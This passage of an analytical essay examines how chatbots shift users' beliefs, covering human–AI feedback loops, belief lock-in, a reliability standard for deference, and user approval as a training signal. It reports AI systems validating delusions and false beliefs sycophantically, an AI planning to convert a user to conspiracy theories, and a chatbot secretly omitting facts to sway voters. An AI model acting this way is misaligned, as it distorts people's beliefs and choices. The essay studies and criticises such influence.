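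All the participants used a chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering the same questions every day. About 10% of those who started dropped out, and those who stayed may have liked the chatbot more than those who left. The study measured willingness to take advice, not changes in belief. But if that willingness grows with use, a weight of advice measured in one session will understate the chatbot's later influence.

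Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer, three-week study of conversations about personal dilemmas. Sycophantic AI made people feel good at the time, but the researchers saw no increase in intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one may be wrong.

### When an AI learns from people and passes it back

In all these studies, the model's weights stayed the same. A slower loop can form when developers train an AI on people's judgments and other people then learn from the AI. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) studied one cycle of this loop.

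Researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. They then trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it labeled 65% of new sets "sad".

The model exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. Suppose the answers were random except that 53% of them were "sad". The faces would then be useless for predicting the answers, so the most accurate strategy would be to answer "sad" every time. When Glickman and Sharot trained the model on labels like these, it did that. It didn't exaggerate the bias when they trained it on accurate labels with the same small bias.

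Next, 50 new participants judged sets of faces. For each set, they gave a first answer, saw the biased AI's answer and could then change their own. Before the AI was introduced, they answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. With the AI, their first answers went from 50.7% "sad" in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the sixth. They had learned the AI's bias and were applying it to new faces.

When people took the AI's place in the chain, participants who had studied the first group's answers responded "sad" 55% of the time, and those who then learned from them showed no significant increase in bias. People who saw the AI's answers but thought they came from a person ended up responding "sad" 55.3% of the time, compared with 61.4% for those who knew the source. So the AI had more influence both because its answers were more biased and because people gave more weight to answers they knew came from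 an AI.

The same process can improve people's judgment. People estimating the direction of moving dots became more accurate when they worked with an accurate algorithm. They thought this algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one had, although both had moved their estimates by about the same amount.

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they didn't train a second AI on the judgments of people the first one had biased. A second AI might well have been more biased than the first, since its training answers would have leaned further toward "sad". But the original participants lost most of their bias with practice, and this kind of correction could slow or stop the loop.

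### The lock-in hypothesis

Later work has looked for this kind of feedback loop outside the laboratory. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people and language models could reinforce each other's beliefs until a whole population settles on a false belief and resists evidence against it.

In their formal model, *n* people try to estimate an unknown number, such as how many months late a tram line will be. Each person keeps making noisy measurements. They tell an AI their estimates and how confident they are, and the AI combines these reports into its own estimate, which it sends back. People treat that estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinions.

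Let λ(AI) be the fraction of each person's reported confidence that the AI accepts, and λ(people) the fraction of the AI's confidence that each person accepts. One unit of confidence from everyone comes back to each person as

*n* × λ(AI) × λ(people)

units. With 100 people and both fractions at 0.05, only a quarter of it comes back, so the echo fades and new measurements eventually bring everyone to the truth. With both at 0.2, it comes back four times as large. Confidence then grows faster than evidence arrives, and early errors become permanent. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to miss the truth whenever the product is above 1.

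"Miss the truth" means only that the group doesn't settle on exactly the right number. If a hundred people make unbiased measurements, their early average may be very close to that number. A small permanent error would matter less than being unable to respond if the world changed.

The threshold also depends on how the AI combines the reports. If it gives each of the 100 people a hundredth of the weight, the product equals λ(people), so lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. The researchers acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to shrink as a group grows.

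They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, which repeatedly consulted an authority that had read all their opinions. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the copies ended up close together near one end of the scale. But the authority was also GPT-4.1 Nano, so the copies might have drifted toward the model's default stance even without a feedback loop.

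### Evidence from chat records

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT for about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their diversity score is high when two randomly chosen concepts are usually far apart on the tree. The main analysis covered concepts about morality, politics or religion.

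Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers then checked whether the trend changed when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on that date suggests that the switch contributed to it. On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three switches. At one of them, most of the other measures showed no significant change.

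They also followed the most active 1% of users, to check that the results didn't just reflect a change in who used the website. All six estimates pointed to lower diversity after new versions arrived, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not (*p* = 0.07).

A bend in the diversity trend when a new model version replaces an old one doesn't show that people's beliefs passed through the model and back. The new version may be better at certain tasks, so people bring it different ones, which would happen whether or not the developer had trained it on recent conversations. Something else on the website may also have changed at about the same time. The researchers say they don't yet know why diversity fell, and describe the evidence as early.

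The score also measures which subjects people write about, not what they think about them. It falls if everyone starts asking about abortion, even if they disagree as much as ever, and it doesn't change if everyone keeps writing about different subjects but adopts the model's opinion on each.

### Who moved in a whole population?

Answering this requires asking people and models the same questions over time. Suppose in January a city's residents put the chance of the tram line opening on time at 40% on average, and a popular chatbot puts it at 70%. By December, the residents who use the chatbot average 46%, and its latest version answers 52%. The gap has shrunk by 24 points, from 30 to 6, and the users' shift accounts for 6 of those 24 points, or 25%.

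If residents who don't use the chatbot have gone from 40 to 44, perhaps only 2 of the users' 6 points are due to using it. But people choose whether to use a chatbot, so the two groups' views may have been changing differently anyway. Non-users may also have picked up the chatbot's view from friends or from articles written with its help, in which case the comparison understates its influence.

The model changes in steps, with each new release. Researchers can ask the January version the same question in December, if the developer still makes it available. If it still answers 70 without searching the web, the new release accounts for the 18-point drop. The developer may have added recent news to the training data or changed its guidelines, so users didn't necessarily cause the drop. To find out whether they did, the developer could train two otherwise identical versions, one with recent conversations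 and one without, and compare their answers.

Developers could also measure how the AI changes users' beliefs by giving a new version to a random half of users and leaving the rest on the old one for a few weeks. Any later difference between the two groups' beliefs would be due to the version. Qiu and colleagues argue that AI companies are well placed to run randomised experiments on their own chatbots. They suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for some volunteers.

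People can become more alike without their average answer changing. If half the residents start at 20 and half at 60, and the two groups finish at 38 and 42, the average is 40 both times. A study of sameness therefore has to record how spread out people's answers are, as well as the average.

People who learn the same fact should agree more afterwards, so less spread in people's decisions isn't necessarily a bad sign. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the ordinary chatbot made people's decisions more alike and also improved their accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on problems with a right answer.

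Mistakes could help separate learning from copying. Researchers could look for questions that the old and new versions of a model both get wrong, but in different ways. If users switch from the old version's mistake to the new one's after a release, and non-users don't, the model has probably moved the users' beliefs. A newspaper or a shared experience would be unlikely to produce the same change on the same date.

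## Which imbalances of influence should count as an alignment failure?

If a person moves 40 points toward a chatbot and the chatbot moves 10 toward her, the imbalance alone doesn't show that anything went wrong. If the question is about tram lines, she may know little about them, while the chatbot may have data on hundreds. The less informed side should usually move more, and moving equally could leave both further from the truth than necessary. To call an imbalance a failure, we need a standard for how far each side should have moved.

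### How far each side should move

For questions with a correct numerical answer, the standard is the reliability benchmark, which is the weight a person should give the AI if each side counts in proportion to its accuracy. Suppose a person and a chatbot estimate how many days late a tram line will open. The person says 30 and the chatbot says 80. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, so knowing one side's error doesn't help predict the other's.

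Let *P* be the variance of the person's errors (the average of their squares) and *A* the variance of the chatbot's. If she gives the chatbot a weight of *w*, her final estimate is (1 − *w*) × 30 + *w* × 80, and the variance of its error is

(1 − *w*)² × *P* + *w*² × *A*.

This is smallest where its slope is zero, so −2(1 − *w*)*P* + 2*wA* = 0, which gives

*w* = *P* / (*P* + *A*).

If her typical error is 20 days and the chatbot's is 10, the variances are 400 and 100, and *w* is 400/500, or 0.8. Her estimate deserves the remaining weight of 0.2, so both should move to 70. That is a move of 40 days for her and 10 for the chatbot, so her gap share should be 80%. If both have a typical error of 20 days, *w* is 0.5 and they should meet at 55.

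On this view, failure is the difference between the actual weight and the warranted one, whether the actual weight is too high or too low. Suppose both sides finish at 50, as in the original example, but her typical error is 20 days and the chatbot's is 10. She gave the chatbot a weight of 0.4 when 0.8 was warranted, and it gave her 0.6 when 0.2 was warranted. Both end up 20 days away from the best estimate they could have made together, even though the compromise looks fair.

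The same arithmetic works for credences based on past cases. If her 30% comes from 10 earlier lines and the chatbot's 80% from 40 different ones, then 35 of the 50 lines (3 + 32) opened on time, or 70%.

A person and a chatbot that rely on the same newspapers will tend to make the same mistakes. If *C* is the correlation between their errors multiplied by both typical errors, the formula becomes

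*w* = (*P* − *C*) / (*P* + *A* − 2*C*).

| Typical errors, person and AI | Correlation | Warranted weight on the AI | Typical error after combining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 and 10 | 0 | 0.80 | 8.9 |
| 20 and 10 | 0.3 | 0.89 | 9.8 |
| 20 and 10 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 20 and 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 14.1 |
| 20 and 20 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 17.3 |

Correlation makes the less accurate side's estimate less useful, and in this example that estimate adds nothing at a correlation of 0.5. If both sides are equally accurate, correlation leaves the weight at 0.5 but reduces the benefit of combining the estimates.

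Bias also changes how much weight she should give the chatbot. Suppose instructions to argue for one side push its estimates 20 days too high or too low, and she doesn't know which. Its average squared error rises from 100 to 500, and the warranted weight falls to 400/900, or 0.44.

Researchers can estimate these quantities by scoring both sides' first answers to questions with known answers, but users rarely can. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) compares a chatbot with a washing machine that predicts when its cycle will end. The owner soon learns how far to trust the prediction, because she sees when the machine stops. Few people check a chatbot this way. The paper cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to verify them. A person can therefore give an AI a weight that is sensible given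 what she knows but far from what its accuracy warrants. In that case, the developer may be more at fault than she is.

### Should the AI's judgment replace one's own?

Philosophers disagree about how to treat someone who knows more than you do. Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's judgment should replace your own reasons on the question, not just add to them. Lange considers how this view would apply to AI and describes the main argument for it, which is that if an authority has reliably outperformed you, mixing in your own reasoning risks making you less accurate.

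For numerical estimates, whether a person loses accuracy by simply adopting the AI's estimate depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose her typical error is 20, the AI's is 10, and the errors are independent. If she adopts the AI's estimate, her typical error is 10, but if she keeps a weight of 0.2 on her own, it is 8.9. In this example, keeping some weight on her own estimate stops helping once the correlation between the errors reaches 0.5.

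Zagzebski's view does better on yes-or-no questions, where there is no middle answer. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 70%, with independent errors. The AI is right and the person wrong in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of cases, while the person is right and the AI wrong in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. If she has no other information, she should adopt the AI's answer whenever they disagree, but with only 27/34, or about 79%, confidence. Her own judgment affects how sure she should be and whether a second opinion is worth seeking, but not which answer she should give.

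Lange rejects full replacement for several reasons. The AI may lack a fact that the user knows, and its good record may lead her to assume it has considered that fact. An AI that also shapes what people read can make its own errors harder to notice. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis has no basis left for further reasoning.

On the view he prefers, in which the AI's output counts as one reason among many, a person should defer by default but hold back if

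- the question is outside the area where the AI has proved reliable,
- the AI shows systematic bias or recurring errors,
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or
- she has evidence that the AI probably didn't consider.

This rule resembles Zagzebski's view in ordinary cases, where the person simply defers. It differs in that the person has to recognise the exceptions for themselves. The experiments with planted errors suggest that people often fail to do this, and the freedom to overrule a good AI will sometimes make them less accurate. Lange also thinks few current systems would easily qualify as authorities, partly because users need ways to check their reliability and detect exceptions. A more accurate model doesn't automatically provide those.

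People may also grant authority for poor reasons. Lack and colleagues argue that a model looks like a careful thinker when it displays its reasoning step by step, even though the steps don't always reflect how it reached its answer. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't claim that displayed reasoning always increases deference. Researchers could test it by showing people the same answers with and without the steps. If the steps led people to give more weight to right and wrong answers alike, the extra weight would be unwarranted. If the steps helped people spot the wrong answers, displaying them would be useful.

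### Questions about values

An AI's track record can't show how much weight to give its view on whether a city should spend money on trams or parks. Researchers can score a forecast of passenger numbers, but they have no agreed way to score a preference for mobility over green space. One response is to count it as an alignment failure whenever an AI changes what a person values.

That is too strict, since teachers and friends change people's values all the time, often for the better. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that tutoring and therapy systems may be worth having because they influence people. The paper asks which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve.

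In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would if he came to believe them. The first exposure scores −100 by his present preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. An AI that maximises his total satisfaction, judged at each step by the preferences he has then, will convert him if it plans over at least three steps. Other ways of choosing which preferences count have their own problems.

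| Preferences used to judge the AI | Problem |
| --- | --- |
| Those Bob has at each moment | The AI gains by converting him |
| Those he has at the end | The AI may influence him in any way that leaves him satisfied |
| Those he has at the start | If he starts as a believer, the AI keeps him one |
| Those he would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help him develop better ones |
| All those he could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy |

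Carroll and colleagues compared eight such standards, and each either allowed objectionable influence or could make the AI too cautious to be useful. They also note that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence looks desirable. For instance, Bob might dread exercise until he tries it and then love it. We therefore can't tell from preferences alone which changes are legitimate.

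A better criterion is how the change came about. Suppose a woman who wants to protect parkland opposes the tram, and a chatbot tells her that the road scheme she supports would destroy more parkland than the tram would. If she changes her mind, it is because of something she already cares about, and she can check the claim. If the chatbot instead tells her that all decent people support trams, it pressures her without giving her a reason.

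If moral questions have correct answers, a wiser AI may deserve extra weight on values too. But nobody can calculate how much without an agreed way to identify the wiser party.

### Hidden influence

Influence seems more troubling when a person doesn't notice it, or when it works through flattery or exhaustion. Guingrich and colleagues describe how defaults, rankings and framing can shape a person's beliefs without the person noticing. But a ban on all unnoticed influence would rule out every answer, because any answer has a tone, an order and a selection of facts.

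A more practical test is whether the influence would persist if the person knew about it. In the disclosure experiment, about half of the persuasive chatbot's effect disappeared when people saw the chatbot's instructions, so that half was suspect by this test. Telling someone that an honest answer lists the cheapest option first would probably change its effect much less.

Disclosure is an imperfect test of whether influence is legitimate, because a warning can make people discount good arguments along with bad ones. Illegitimate influence can also survive disclosure. For example, a lonely person may know that a chatbot flatters her and still come to share its opinions. So it also helps to check whether good reasons move people more than bad ones.

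### Would the person endorse the change, and could she undo it?

Another criterion is whether the person would accept the change on reflection, but the influence may also have changed how she reflects. Bob, for example, objects to conspiracy theories beforehand and welcomes them afterwards. Carroll and colleagues borrow an opposite case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. If an AI pushes him into it, he endorses the push beforehand and regrets it afterwards.

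If we asked people whether they approve only before the change, we would therefore accept the AI's treatment of the poet, and if we asked only afterwards, we would accept its treatment of Bob. Requiring approval both times would rule out both, but we would also have to condemn a teacher whose pupil resents the lessons and is later grateful for them. When the two answers differ, it is better to treat that as a reason to investigate than as proof of failure.

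Reversibility has a similar problem, because genuine learning can be hard to undo. Someone who understands why tram projects run late can't easily stop understanding it, but she should still be able to change her mind when new evidence arrives. Guingrich and colleagues distinguish delegating an inquiry from handing over the belief itself. A person who delegates an inquiry asks an AI to gather arguments and then decides for herself. If she hands over the belief, she may keep it only because the AI continues to affirm it. She may then be unable to say in her own words why she believes it, and if she lost access to the AI, she would have no way to reconsider.

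### Is user approval a safe guide?

Developers can't interview every user before and after a conversation, but they can count how many give a thumbs-up. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested whether such ratings reveal harmful influence. They first used Claude models to assess 1.5 million conversations between people and Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less true to her own values, or her actions less consistent with those values. Deference alone doesn't count, and neither does losing a skill she no longer needs, such as navigating by the stars. This definition fits the reliability benchmark on factual questions, since someone who follows an accurate AI ends up with more accurate beliefs.

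Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as Claude confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations a day. Severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but fewer than 1% of those about software.

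In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that the person had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, signs that the person had acted out of line with their values. Some people had sent messages written by Claude and then said the words weren't really theirs. Both rates are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

The ratings are uncertain. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a system that always answered "mild" would also be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

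To study approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which people appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was below average only when people showed signs of having acted or made value judgments against their own values. That exception partly results from the method, because the researchers identified many of those cases by expressions of regret.

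Approval is therefore an unsafe guide, because it can reveal influence that people notice and dislike, but someone who has accepted a false belief has no reason to complain. The higher ratings don't prove that people prefer being misled, since the researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a different reply. Some users may also have wanted the AI to decide for them.

Training on approval could reinforce the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt. As the preference model chose from more of these replies, the share of its choices that were disempowering hardly changed. On these artificial prompts, it neither strongly encouraged disempowering replies nor reliably discouraged them.

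### One system, millions of people

Influence that helps each person can still harm a group. Suppose 100 residents estimate the tram delay independently, each with a typical error of 20 days. Their average estimate has a typical error of 20/√100, or 2 days, because most errors cancel out. Now suppose each resident gives the same chatbot's estimate the warranted weight of 0.8. The typical individual error falls from 20 days to 8.9, but the typical error of the average rises from 2 days to about 8. This is because every resident's estimate now includes 0.8 of the chatbot's error, which is typically 10 days.

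The city's forecast is worse than it would have been, even though no resident has made a mistake. This could matter for elections, juries and scientific disputes, where groups benefit from people making different errors.

Uniform influence should count as an alignment failure when it leaves a group less able to notice and correct a shared error, as in the lock-in models described earlier. There are good reasons not to count it as a failure in itself. Encyclopedias and newspapers also influence millions of people, and residents who all read the same newspaper never had independent errors. And for many decisions, the average opinion doesn't matter. A patient, for example, wants her own diagnosis to be right, whatever its effect on the average.

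Guingrich and colleagues point out that most language model users rely on only a few models, so an update to one could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction. A single user can't prevent this, but institutions can limit the damage by recording people's own estimates before they consult the AI. In the example, the city would then have the average of the residents' own estimates, which is off by 2 days, and each resident's improved private forecast.

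### When an AI gives way to a person

The benchmark also applies to the AI's movement. The chatbot that should have dropped to 70 failed by dropping to 50, and it would also have failed by staying at 80. When the question is about her own life, such as how long her walk to the tram stop takes, she is usually more accurate, so the AI should do most of the moving.

An AI can also respect a decision without changing its view of the facts. If she buys a flat near the tram line despite the forecast, the chatbot can help with the paperwork and still expect a delay of 70 days. It would be a failure to start predicting an early opening because she had made up her mind.

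An AI that gives way to a user can also start the kind of feedback loop described earlier. Sharma and colleagues found that in conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common cause was Claude validating what the user already thought. Outright fabrication was rare. Most of these conversations became more distorted over time, with users seeking confirmation and building on it.

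### What developers and the law require

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a version in October 2026 organised around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

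Other parts of OpenAI's policy concern models giving way to users. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, OpenAI explained that only an explicit instruction should override a model's truthfulness and objectivity. A user who wants a different factual stance has to ask for it, so that the shift is visible. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

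OpenAI also promised in March not to use its own system messages, the background instructions in products such as ChatGPT, to deliberately compromise objectivity. This promise doesn't cover products that other companies build with OpenAI's models. OpenAI said it aims to optimise for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the October version similar in philosophy to its predecessor and complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they help little with difficult cases.

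Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses several of the criteria more directly. It tells Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and to treat any influence it would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. It allows reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. It also notes that Claude, because it talks with so many people, can affect society more than an individual with the same opinions.

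Companies can check whether a model's replies follow such rules, and OpenAI published a set of test scenarios for this purpose. But replies to test prompts don't show how users' beliefs change. To learn that, developers would need the before-and-after measurements and control groups used in research.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its ban on manipulation is narrow. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Ordinary sycophancy could distort many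 beliefs without meeting these conditions.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias and can disregard or override the output. Awareness may not help much. Jones and colleagues warned their participants that the adviser might be wrong, and many still gave up correct answers. The Act also doesn't set a standard for how much reliance is too much. The reliability benchmark is an attempt to set one for factual questions.

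### Three cases

A transport planner estimates that a line will open 30 days late, and an AI estimates 80. After comparing their data, both settle on 70. The planner's typical error is 20 days and the AI's is 10.

A man suspects that his partner is manipulating him. A chatbot that has heard only his side agrees and writes a message ending the relationship. He sends it unchanged and gives the chatbot a thumbs-up.

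A campaign group runs a chatbot that answers questions about a referendum on a tram tax. Everything it says is true, but the group has secretly instructed it to leave out the costs. Voters who use it move an average of six points toward the group's position.

| Criterion | Planner | Break-up message | Referendum chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight given to the AI | 0.8, as warranted | Probably too high, since it heard one side | Probably too high, since its selection of facts is biased |
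| Values | Hardly involved | Central, and the chatbot judged for him | Involved, because voters must weigh costs against benefits |
| Hidden influence | None apparent | He may not realise that it might have agreed with his partner too | Yes, the instructions are secret |
| Endorsement and reversal | She can revise the forecast at any time | He approves now but may regret a message he can't take back | Many voters would probably object, and the vote may be hard to reverse |
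| Scale | A concern only if many planners use the same AI | A concern if it treats many couples this way | Every user gets a push in the same direction |
| Giving way | The AI moved 10 days, as warranted | It accepted his suspicion without good evidence | It never gives way |

The planner's beliefs moved four times as far as the AI's, and nothing went wrong. The break-up is an alignment failure because the chatbot had no good basis for agreeing with the man and took over a decision that depended on his own values. It would be a failure even if he was right about his partner, and even though he gave the chatbot a thumbs-up.

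The referendum chatbot produced a much smaller shift than the planner's AI, but it fails more of the criteria than either of the others. OpenAI's promise about its own system messages wouldn't apply, because the campaign group wrote the instructions. The AI Act generally treats a system intended to influence how people vote in a referendum as high-risk. Its ban on manipulation could also apply, depending on whether a court considered a six-point shift, produced entirely with true statements, to be significant harm.
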